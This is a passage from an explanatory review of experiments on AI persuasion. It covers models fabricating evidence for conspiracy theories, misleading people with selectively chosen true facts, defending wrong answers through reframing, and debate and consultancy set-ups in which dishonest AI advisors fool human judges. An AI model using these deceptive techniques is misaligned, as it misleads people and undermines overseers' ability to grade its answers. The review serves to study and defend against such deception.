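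OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. Automated checks found that standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version whose safeguards the research organisation FAR.AI had removed.

Large changes in belief were more common after debunking than after promotion, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Debunking led some people to abandon the theory almost completely, while promotion more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it. The researchers looked at this only after seeing the data, but they found the same pattern in the fourth experiment.

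People in the first two experiments also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's. That finding is less secure than the belief results. When Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, from all four experiments, the debunking model's arguments got the higher ratings.

None of the experiments had a control group that talked about something unrelated. The researchers relied instead on earlier studies with the same method, in which unrelated conversations changed belief very little. The effects in both directions could still be somewhat exaggerated.

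### The truth constraint

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed the model to invent evidence. They instructed it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. This cut the average gain for the conspiracy theory by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and left debunking about as effective as before.

The constraint made the model less persuasive in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't. Often it began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations. In the other 85%, the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction largely to the conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory, but their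 figures suggest that about half of it came from weaker arguments in the rest.

This comparison is between separately recruited groups, because the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to a constrained or an unconstrained model. The people in the third experiment were also about 11 years younger on average. But debunking worked about as well on them as on the earlier groups, so they don't seem to have been harder to persuade in general. Age also didn't predict how much people's beliefs changed when the researchers pooled all four experiments.

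### Misleading people with true facts

The constraint made the model more accurate. An AI fact-checker with web access scored factual claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted those below 40 as false. Among claims supporting the conspiracy theory, 22.8% were false for standard GPT-4o and 5.9% under the constraint. When the constrained model did argue for the theory, it still increased belief by seven to eight points.

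A model can create a false impression by choosing which true statements to make, a practice psychologists call paltering. Suppose someone wonders whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. A model could truthfully say that the CIA once tested LSD on citizens without their knowledge, and not mention that the trails behind aircraft are condensation. The statement about the CIA would pass a fact-check, but it isn't evidence that aircraft spray chemicals.

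Most of the claims supporting the theories were accurate even without the constraint. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, close to the overall averages. A truth constraint that checks each sentence separately will therefore miss much of the deception, because people are often misled by the selection of facts and the conclusion those facts seem to support.

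### GPT-5.2's refusals

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used four newer models with their makers' default safeguards. The researchers told all four models that they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 mostly complied, and each raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when promoting it.

When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false. As a result, people assigned to hear the case for a conspiracy theory ended up believing it 14 points less.

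GPT-5.2 shows that a capable model can resist this kind of instruction even when researchers don't add a truth constraint. But the experiment tested one set of prompts on one type of claim, and it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would also refuse to argue for a wrong quiz answer. Someone who wants to mislead people can also choose a model that is more likely to comply.

Among the other three models, about 41% of Claude's claims in support of the theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Yet Claude increased belief the most, by an average of 23.2 points, and Gemini the least, by 16.1. This suggests that a model doesn't persuade better just by lying more, but three models that differ in many other ways are too few to show that lying is ineffective.

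### Correction and public posts

After each conversation promoting a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information. A new instance of GPT-4o then read the transcript and rebutted the false claims in it. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, one participant suspected that the government sprayed chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o offered fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction.

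The correction came within minutes, drew on a complete record of what the first model had written, and reached participants who had just learned that the first model may have misled them. People outside an experiment will seldom get all three advantages. The result does show that participants hadn't become attached to the new belief in the few minutes they had held it.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to publish it. After a debunking conversation, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one against it rose by 22.2 points. The models that promoted theories changed posts far less. Among these models, Claude had the largest effect, an increase of 8.8 points in supportive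 posts, which was not quite statistically significant.

Truth had a clear advantage in what participants said they would share, although the three compliant models had moved private belief about equally in both directions. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false could damage their reputation. But the participants didn't actually post anything.

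### What conversation adds

In the exchange about Luther's name, the quiz taker asked a sensible question and got a specific, invented source in reply. A written explanation would have had to anticipate that question. Costello and colleagues' models also began with the participant's description of the theory, so they could address that person's reasons for finding it plausible or doubtful.

Conversation generally persuades more than a fixed text. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes a study by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere in which more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. The conversations were about 41% to 52% more persuasive than single static messages, depending on the model. The study didn't compare true claims with false ones, so it can't show whether conversation helps deception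 more than honesty.

Jones and colleagues also found conversation much more persuasive than a static hint, but their hint only named an answer ("The correct answer is: A"). The difference therefore combines the effect of giving reasons with the effect of being able to reply. *Just the Facts* showed that a single tailored message can produce some of the persuasive effect without a conversation.

A conversational style may itself make people less careful. In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

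### What short paid sessions leave unknown

Nobody knows how long a false belief from one of these conversations would last. Liu and colleagues measured answers only during the quiz, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative AI conversations with 1,035 people, measured beliefs only straight afterwards. Honest persuasion can have lasting effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and the effect remained two months later. The usual ethical practice of correcting participants before they go home rules out a matching test of deception, which would leave people misinformed for two months.

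Participants in these studies were also easier to reach than people in everyday life, and in some ways easier to persuade. The researchers paid them to focus on one source. Liu and colleagues required at least two minutes on each question and banned web searches, so a quiz taker couldn't look up the Erfurt registry. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and that experiments like these skip the harder step.

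Other features of the experiments probably made people warier than usual. Quiz takers knew that the advice might be unhelpful, and Costello and colleagues warned participants in the consent form that information in the study might be inaccurate. Someone who asks a familiar assistant a question at home gets no such warning about that particular answer, and may trust the assistant after months of mostly correct answers.

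## Experiments with one advisor or two opposing advisors

People in the conversation experiments often knew something about the claims they were judging, which gave them some protection. In another group of experiments, researchers withhold the facts from the judge, who has to choose between two answers using mostly what an advisor reveals. These experiments come from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers score each choice as right or wrong, so unlike studies of belief change, these experiments show whether people judge well enough to grade an AI system's answers.

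### How consultancy and debate work

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction short stories from QuALITY, a hard reading-comprehension dataset. For each question, it kept the right answer and the most plausible wrong one.

In a consultancy, a single advisor, the consultant, has read the story but the judge hasn't. The researchers randomly assign the consultant one of the two answers to argue for, whether or not it is correct. The judge first reads the question and both answers and estimates how likely each is to be right. Because the stories are fiction, judges nearly always start close to 50:50. The consultant then makes a case in up to 1,500 characters, of which 500 can be quotes from the story. The software highlights genuine quotes, so the judge knows that the wording is real, but the consultant chooses which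 lines to show. The judge asks questions or raises doubts, revises the probabilities, and either asks for another round or stops and submits the latest probabilities as the verdict.

In a debate, two advisors who have both read the story argue for opposite answers. They write their opening statements at the same time and then take turns. Each can attack the other's claims or quote lines that the other left out. Each gets half the space a consultant gets, so the judge reads no more per round than in a consultancy.

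### Why half the advice is wrong

If the consultant always argued for the right answer, a judge could score 100% by agreeing every time. When the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees scores only 50%. This also makes consultancy more comparable to debate, where one of the two answers is always wrong.

Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human approval. In such training, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. If raters can't tell true answers from ones that merely sound true, they reward both.

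With an even split, the judge's accuracy depends on two rates:

accuracy = ½ × share of right answers accepted + ½ × (1 − share of wrong answers accepted)

This simplifies to 50% plus half the gap between the two rates. A judge who believes no consultant therefore also scores 50%.

The sessions in which the consultant argues for a wrong answer directly test whether people resist a deceptive explanation. In those sessions, the share of judges who accept the consultant's answer is both the compliance rate and the false acceptance rate.

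### How often a lone advisor fools the judge

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people from New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, who took turns as advisors and judges. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time, and judges were right in 74% of all 96 human consultancies. If about half of those sessions had a dishonest consultant, judges believed honest consultants about 88% of the time. The 40% would then come from about 48 sessions, so the true rate at which dishonest consultants fool judges could plausibly be between 26% and 54%.

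Judges of human consultants usually picked the right answer, but they were so confident in some wrong answers that they scored no better on average than if they had always said 50:50. Their score for each session was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50:50 and stopped at once would score −1, and one who ended up 90% sure of the wrong answer would score about −3.3. Judges of human consultants averaged −1.24, and the penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of that.

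The researchers also ran 76 consultancies with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It argued poorly for wrong answers, and judges were right 87% of the time when it was dishonest but only 74% when it was honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell which side GPT-4 was on when it lied clumsily, but could never fully rule out that an honest consultant was lying. They also suspect that its training in helpfulness and honesty made it a poor liar. This result is now outdated. By 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already better than paid humans at arguing for wrong answers in the quiz described earlier.

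*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used only AI advisors and made them more persuasive by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument and a model pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. Human judges answered 60% of the QuALITY questions correctly with no advice and 78% with a single AI advisor (a "consultant"), so an advisor who was dishonest half the time still helped them on balance.

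The most recent of these experiments found no such benefit. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned it, and the false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Eighty people picked a statement, questioned a consultant (Claude Opus 4.5) over three rounds, and picked again. Before the questioning 41 of them were right (51.25%), and afterwards 39 were (48.75%). Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

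The average stayed flat even though many people changed their answers. Of the 41 people who started with the right answer, 18 gave it up (44%), and of the 39 who started with the wrong one, 16 corrected it (41%). People who simply followed their consultant would produce roughly this pattern, because half the consultants argued for the wrong statement.

Verified quotes probably explain much of the difference between these results. In the story experiments, even a dishonest consultant had to show the judge some genuine text, and the judge could ask for more. Carro and colleagues' participants had only the consultant's claims to go on. The judges also differed. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people over several weeks and kept the 21 who gave the best verdicts and written reasons. Carro and colleagues recruited participants online, and each judged one session.

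### What an opponent adds

The table gives the judges' accuracy in each set-up. In the last row, the two figures under "No advice" are the starting accuracies of the consultancy group and the debate group.

| Advisors | No advice | One advisor | Two advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (2023) | about 50% | 74% (96 sessions) | 84% (154 sessions) |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 50% | 80% (76 sessions) | 78% (87 sessions) |
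| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | 51% and 41% | 49% (80 people) | 58% (92 people) |

In three of the four rows, judges did about ten points better with two advisors than with one. The exception is GPT-4 in 2023, which repeated its quotes and rarely engaged with its opponent's arguments.

These comparisons are all less certain than they look in the table. The ten-point gap between human debates and human consultancies could be anywhere from about zero to 21 points, given the margin of error. Michael and colleagues also didn't assign sessions to debate or consultancy at random, because they added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates.

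In the main test by Khan and colleagues, judges were more accurate with two opposing advisors (debate) than with one (consultancy), both when they could question the advisors and when they only read a transcript. Questioning the advisors made no difference to accuracy in debate. The test collected 953 verdicts, but they came from 21 people answering the same 47 questions, so they provide less evidence than 953 independent verdicts would.

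Carro and colleagues report as their main human result that the debate group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. That group started well below chance, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean. Its final accuracy, 53 right out of 92, isn't clearly better than guessing, and its nine-point lead over the consultancy group is only about one standard error.

Better evidence comes from two further groups in the same study, who read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, about 320 people in total, accuracy rose from roughly 48% to 59%. That gain is more believable than one of 16 points, and 59% is clearly above chance in a sample of that size, though still low for a grader.

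Most encouragingly, 19 of the 54 people in the original debate group who started out wrong corrected themselves, while only four of the 38 who started out right switched to a wrong answer. With a single consultant, people switched from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong.

Debate also made judges' confidence a more useful guide to whether they were right. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges of written debates were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. A grader could therefore pass the less certain cases to someone else. People who were at least 75% sure in Carro and colleagues' study were right 74% of the time, a similar but weaker result.

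### Whether a second advisor protects the judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, based it on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The errors in consultancy give that idea some support. Michael and colleagues' judges chose wrongly in about 25 human consultancies, and in 52% of these a dishonest consultant withheld evidence that would have settled the question and that an opponent could have quoted. Khan and colleagues also found that judges most often reached a wrong verdict because they failed to get key quotes from a dishonest consultant.

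An opponent can also reduce the judge's work by keeping an advisor honest. Human debates took 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies took four, although consultants supplied more quotes per round. Michael and colleagues think that a claim becomes more credible when a capable opponent could have refuted it but didn't, so the judge needs less direct evidence.

The protection works only if the judge notices the refutation. In nine of the roughly 24 human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it. In eight, the judge stopped after one round, or immediately after switching sides, before the debaters could respond. In 11, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. Some debates fall into more than one of these categories. In at least one session, an honest debater lied, thinking it would help.

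Longer minimum debates would prevent some of these errors, and more skilled debaters would prevent others, but more skill would also help the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues tested the effect of persuasiveness with language models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This result favours debate, but it isn't evidence about human judges.

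A judge also needs some way to tell which of two contradictory claims is true. In one of Carro and colleagues' debates about supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The dishonest one said there had been nothing to ban, because nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft for commercial use. Both models sounded confident, so only a judge who already knew about Concorde could tell which was right.

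In the story experiments, both debaters quote from the story, and software verifies the quotes. Khan and colleagues say that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story. When they removed the quotes, their model judges became less accurate. The pooled gain in Carro and colleagues' study suggests that debate can help people a little even without verified evidence, at least on topics that some of them already know a little about.

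Combining several judges' votes may help more than letting them talk. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When people discussed the debate in small groups, their accuracy stayed at about 62%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. The voting result needs repeating because it comes from 72 groups that the researchers put together afterwards.

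### When the advisor is usually right

The even split is useful for measuring resistance, but it exaggerates how much a second advisor would help in practice, because real assistants are right far more than half the time and people know this.

In the 2023 figures, the benefit of debate over a single consultant depends on how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer. By the estimates above, judges with a single human consultant were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest and 60% when the consultant was dishonest. In debate, accuracy was 84%. Replacing the consultant with a debate therefore raises accuracy by 24 points on questions where the consultant would have argued for the wrong answer and lowers it by four on the rest. Debate improves overall accuracy only if the consultant would argue for the wrong answer on more than about one question in seven (4 ÷ 28).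 This calculation is rough, since the 88% is an inference and judges who knew that their consultant was usually honest would have trusted the consultant more.

A judge who believes everything an assistant says will be as accurate as the judges of human debates if the assistant is right 84% of the time. But that judge would be useless as a grader, because they would accept every wrong answer.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people under these more realistic conditions. The researchers told participants that the AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and examined whether extra help would work better than consulting the AI in the ordinary way or simply deferring to it. In the first of two studies, 192 people answered hard questions on which GPT-4 was known to be right 75% of the time. Half just talked to GPT-4, while the other half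 first read its arguments for both possible answers.

Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but it made people more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. This makes sense, because the extra argument supported the right answer only on those questions. On the other three-quarters, it was a deceptive argument for the wrong answer.

Suppose a second argument raises accuracy by 12 points when the assistant is wrong and lowers it by 4 points when the assistant is right. If the assistant is wrong a quarter of the time, the gain (12 × 0.25) and the loss (4 × 0.75) are both 3 points, so overall accuracy doesn't change. In an experiment where the assistant is wrong half the time, the same argument would raise accuracy by 4 points.

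In the second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. Half also got a plan from GPT-4 for checking its claims, but it had no overall benefit. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, so questioning it further may have contributed little. People could have done well by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy will help less as models come to know more of what people know.

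An even split also changes which errors the judge sees. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared consultants who were assigned an answer with "open" consultants, who argue for the answer they think is right. The open consultants chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. All the judges were language models, so the results are only a guide to how people would behave.

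The judges found the open consultants equally convincing whether the consultants had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. Training the consultant on those verdicts would reward its mistakes as often as its correct answers. In an open debate, where one debater chooses a side and another must oppose it, the judges were much better at spotting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

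Judges also did worse when a consultant had chosen the wrong answer than when the researchers had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because models choose wrong answers mostly on hard questions, where judges struggle too, whereas random assignment puts wrong answers on easy and hard questions alike. If so, experiments that assign answers at random make an advisor's errors look easier to catch than they would be in real use.

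## What makes a false explanation convincing

The experiments so far compare false explanations with honest ones or with no explanation, so they don't show why one false explanation works better than another. Researchers can study this by measuring some feature of existing texts and checking whether the texts with more of it persuaded more people. But texts that differ in one feature usually differ in others too, and one of those may be what persuaded people. Researchers can instead change a feature deliberately and randomly decide who sees the changed version. Most of the evidence on logic and wording comes from measuring existing texts. The evidence on length and the number of facts is stronger because some of it comes from deliberate changes.

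### Logical validity

Take the false claim that people on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. Here are two arguments for it:

- **Valid:** People on the Moon can see any structure on Earth that is more than 1,000 kilometres long. The Great Wall is more than 1,000 kilometres long. Therefore people on the Moon can see it.
- **Invalid:** The Great Wall is thousands of kilometres long and took centuries to build. Therefore people on the Moon can see it.

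The valid argument starts from a false statement, but its conclusion follows. The reasons in the invalid argument are both true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because the Wall is also only a few metres wide. Any valid argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false reason, so readers have to check the facts to detect a valid deceptive explanation. In an invalid one, every fact may be correct, and the only error may be in the step from those facts to the conclusion. A model that gave only true reasons could therefore argue for a false claim only with an invalid argument.

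Danry and colleagues classified the explanations in their headline experiment as valid or invalid. They report that invalid deceptive explanations of false headlines were less effective than valid ones (a coefficient of −0.35 on the five-point scale, p = 0.02). They found no clear effect for true headlines (p = 0.13) or for trivia.

The −0.35 needs the same correction as the regression discussed earlier, because it is invalidity's effect on deceptive explanations minus its effect on honest ones (+0.12). For false headlines, the average rating was 2.58 in the valid group and 2.35 in the invalid group, a gap of 0.23 points.

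Those two averages are also inconsistent with the paper's main regression, which puts the average for false headlines with deceptive explanations at 2.64. That is higher than either, which is impossible for an overall average of the two groups. Danry and colleagues write that they limited the validity analysis to ratings with explanations, but their table lists all 11,780 headline ratings, about half of which followed a bare label. If the bare labels ended up in the "valid" group, the published averages for deceptive feedback fit together well. The table below separates the bare labels from the valid explanations, assuming that half of the deceptive explanations were invalid.

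| Deceptive feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with invalid explanation | 2.35 | 2.46 |
| Wrong label with valid explanation | about 2.9 | about 2.3 |

On this reconstruction, an invalid explanation of a false headline added nothing to the effect of the wrong label, and a valid one added about half a point. Danry and colleagues similarly say in their discussion that they found no effect of invalid explanations on false headlines. The gap between valid and invalid explanations may therefore be larger than the one they report.

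It is unclear whether logic caused the gap. The 11 false headlines leave only five or six explanations in each group, and nobody wrote a valid and an invalid version of the same explanation. A valid explanation of a false headline has to assert something false that would settle the question if it were true. Such an explanation is also likely to be more specific and relevant, and readers may have responded to those qualities without noticing the logic.

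### How models defend wrong answers

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) catalogued how models defend wrong answers. For 500 multiple-choice commonsense questions and 600 pairs of sentences whose logical relation is known, they told GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 to convince an audience that a wrong answer was definitely correct. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to search the explanations for ten persuasion strategies.

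The most common strategy is to answer a different question from the one asked. In one example, the first sentence says that two young boys in shorts and sandals are throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water, and the second says that two boys are throwing pebbles into a body of water. The second plainly follows from the first. GPT-4 had to argue that it didn't, so it pointed out that the second sentence leaves out the clothes and the path. Those omissions affect whether the second sentence is complete, but not whether it follows from the first.

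GPT-4 Turbo found this kind of reframing in 92% to 95% of the explanations of sentence pairs, depending on the model and the type of pair. On the commonsense questions, 79% to 90% of explanations emphasized the wrong answer's advantages over the alternatives, and 67% to 79% used evidence selectively. Logical fallacies were less common on these questions (10% to 28%), and appeals to authority appeared in at most 5% of explanations.

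These counts describe the style of the explanations but don't show which parts of it persuade people. The models were following instructions to sound confident and to argue that the other options were wrong. Ajwani and colleagues also expect models to use the same strategies when defending right answers, but had no such explanations to compare.

The explanations had some effect on readers. Crowd workers rated how convincing each wrong answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading the case for it. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53, while Claude's and GPT-3.5's raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10. But the ratings were noisy. Before workers read any explanation, the average for the same set of wrong answers was 2.96 in GPT-4's part of the study and 3.74 in GPT-3.5's, a bigger difference than any model's explanations made.

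### Certainty of wording

To find what might explain Claude's lead in the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues examined several thousand chats in which either Claude or a paid human argued for an answer. The most obvious difference was length, with Claude writing about 70 words per chat and the humans about 14. Claude also used longer sentences and harder vocabulary.

Liu and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate feature:

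contribution of a feature = (how much more Claude used it than humans did) × (how much compliance rose with its use)

The researchers focused on words that signal how certain a speaker is. Maximizers, such as "completely" and "totally", mark the top of a scale. Boosters, such as "deeply", are strong but fall short of the top, and hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably", signal doubt. Taken alone, maximizers contributed about 1.5 points of compliance, because Claude's density of them was 0.15 higher and each unit of density was associated with 10.4 more points.

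The table gives the results when all five features compete in one model. Claude's total lead in that model was 7.9 points.

| Feature | Claude compared with humans | Contribution to Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | About 620 more per quiz taker | 4.8 points (−1.4 to 10.9) |
| Maximizers | More | 1.4 points (0.7 to 2.7) |
| Boosters | Fewer | 0.3 points, not significant |
| Hedges | Fewer | −0.2 points, not significant |
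| Positive tone | About the same | −0.2 points, not significant |

Only the contribution of maximizers is statistically distinguishable from zero, and it accounts for less than a fifth of the lead. The estimate for length is more than three times as large but very uncertain, because Claude wrote so much more than the humans that few chats were similar enough to separate the effect of length from the effect of being Claude. Length may therefore still explain part of the lead. Claude also hedged less than the humans did, but this is a less likely explanation because persuaders who hedged less weren't more successful.

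Mediation doesn't prove that the words caused the compliance. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned quiz takers to Claude or to a human, but they didn't randomly assign the words. A persuader who writes "totally" may also give better reasons or sound more engaged. In a live chat, the quiz taker's agreement can affect the persuader's wording, since it is easier to write "absolutely right" to someone who has already begun to agree. Counting words ignores context, so the "completely" in "I'm not completely sure" counts as a maximizer. Liu and colleagues warn that maximizers may stand in for something the study didn't measure.

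The comparison with DeepSeek is a reason to take that warning seriously. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude, and they were again associated with higher compliance, contributing about 1.6 points. Yet on the questions that both studies used, DeepSeek's overall compliance rate was no higher than the humans', so something else in its messages must have reduced compliance. Repetition is one possible cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted an average of 5.7 repetitive rhetorical patterns in DeepSeek's conversations, 5.3 in Claude's and 3.1 in the humans'. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may start to resist once they recognise a pattern as a persuasive tactic.

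The analysis also combines right and wrong answers, so it suggests that persuaders who sound certain win more agreement, but not that certainty helps a false argument more than a true one.

### Changing the argument on purpose

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested persuasive techniques directly. Two models debated who was guilty in four short detective stories with known solutions. One accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both drew on the same facts and were told not to invent any. In each six-turn debate, the two sides set the scene, made their cases and rebutted each other.

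The researchers then rewrote one side's case and rebuttal to use one of four techniques. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each of 369 people read one debate, either original or rewritten, and named the culprit. They earned an extra $0.50 if they were correct.

The shift in the table is half the difference between how often judges chose a side when its own case used the technique and how often they chose it when the opposing side's case did.

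| Technique | What it relies on | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Early information colours later judgments | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Length | Longer answers seem better | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Jargon | Technical language sounds expert | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Readers overlook flawed reasoning | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
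| All four together | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Together the techniques clearly affected verdicts (p = 0.002), but no single technique had a significant effect. The plan allowed only about 80 judges per technique, so this is due more to the small groups than to the techniques, and the table can't be used to rank them. "Length" is a slightly misleading name, because the longer cases added a supporting reason as well as more words.

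The shift favored whichever side used the technique, whether that side was right or wrong. This is worrying for anyone training a model on human verdicts, because a technique that works equally well for both sides gives the model an advantage unrelated to being correct.

The 8.6-point effect is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary debate, because the rewritten debates were selected for their power to sway a model. Six language models judged them before any person saw them, and the researchers kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. They regenerated the rest. A developer who trained a model against an automatic judge would be selecting in a similar way, so the figure has some relevance to practice, but it doesn't show the effect of a typical long or jargon-filled argument.

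The opponent also never got to respond to the techniques, because the researchers rewrote one side and left the other side's turns unchanged. The rebuttal addressed the original argument and couldn't point out a fallacy that appeared only in the rewrite. The study therefore can't show how well the techniques would work against a live opponent.

Speaking order also seemed to matter. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories kept the same speaking order throughout, so the gap may have arisen because one pair of stories was easier to solve than the other. The two figures together imply an accuracy of roughly 52%, little better than guessing. Judges who can hardly tell from the evidence who is guilty have more reason to go by style, so the techniques might have less effect on questions where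 the evidence is clearer.

After judges gave their verdicts, the researchers asked them whether either side had seemed biased. The 88 people who correctly identified the rewritten side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Spotting the technique may have protected them, or they may have called that side biased because they had already rejected it.

### Density of factual claims

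The largest body of evidence on persuasive features comes from political conversations, where there is usually no right answer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation in which the model argued for an assigned position. This is the study mentioned earlier that found conversations more persuasive than single messages.

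The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others asked for a particular strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. The prompt asking for facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Moral appeals did worse than the basic prompt, as did "deep canvassing", a technique that human campaigners use.

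Because the prompts were assigned at random, the instruction to supply information caused the extra persuasion. It is less certain that the facts themselves did, because the researchers didn't set how many the model used and only counted them afterwards. Prompts that produced more checkable claims were also more persuasive, with opinion shifting about 0.3 points more per additional claim. The correlation across prompts was 0.76, but with only eight prompts its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

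*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters on British policy questions. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Even after two four-hour coaching sessions in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters moved opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI did. When the researchers had the AI send some people replies of about 51 words after about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

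This is much better evidence about length than the quiz's mediation analysis, because the researchers randomly assigned who talked to the slowed-down AI. The conversations had about as many turns as before, so the AI didn't lose its lead because of fewer turns. But the limit changed more than length, since shorter replies leave room for fewer facts and examples and less detail, and a slower AI may also seem less knowledgeable.

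The coached debaters are a small test of whether facts alone make the difference. After coaching, they used 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant (−0.5 to 2.5). The 54% increase was only 1.6 claims, which would add about half a point at the 2025 rate of 0.3 points per claim. The study could not detect an effect that small, so its result is little evidence against the importance of facts.

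In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims using AI and professional fact-checkers. The training methods and prompts that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. One possible reason is that a model prompted for more and more evidence may run out of true claims and generate false ones. If so, the false claims are a by-product and needn't be more persuasive than true ones. The conspiracy conversations fit this explanation, since the model that raised belief most also made the fewest false claims of the three that complied.

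When a writer gives many specific facts, readers can usually infer that the writer knows the subject. That inference is less reliable with a model that can produce 25 checkable claims in a conversation, as one version of GPT-4o did when told to supply information. Few people would check more than one or two of them.

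## Which people resist

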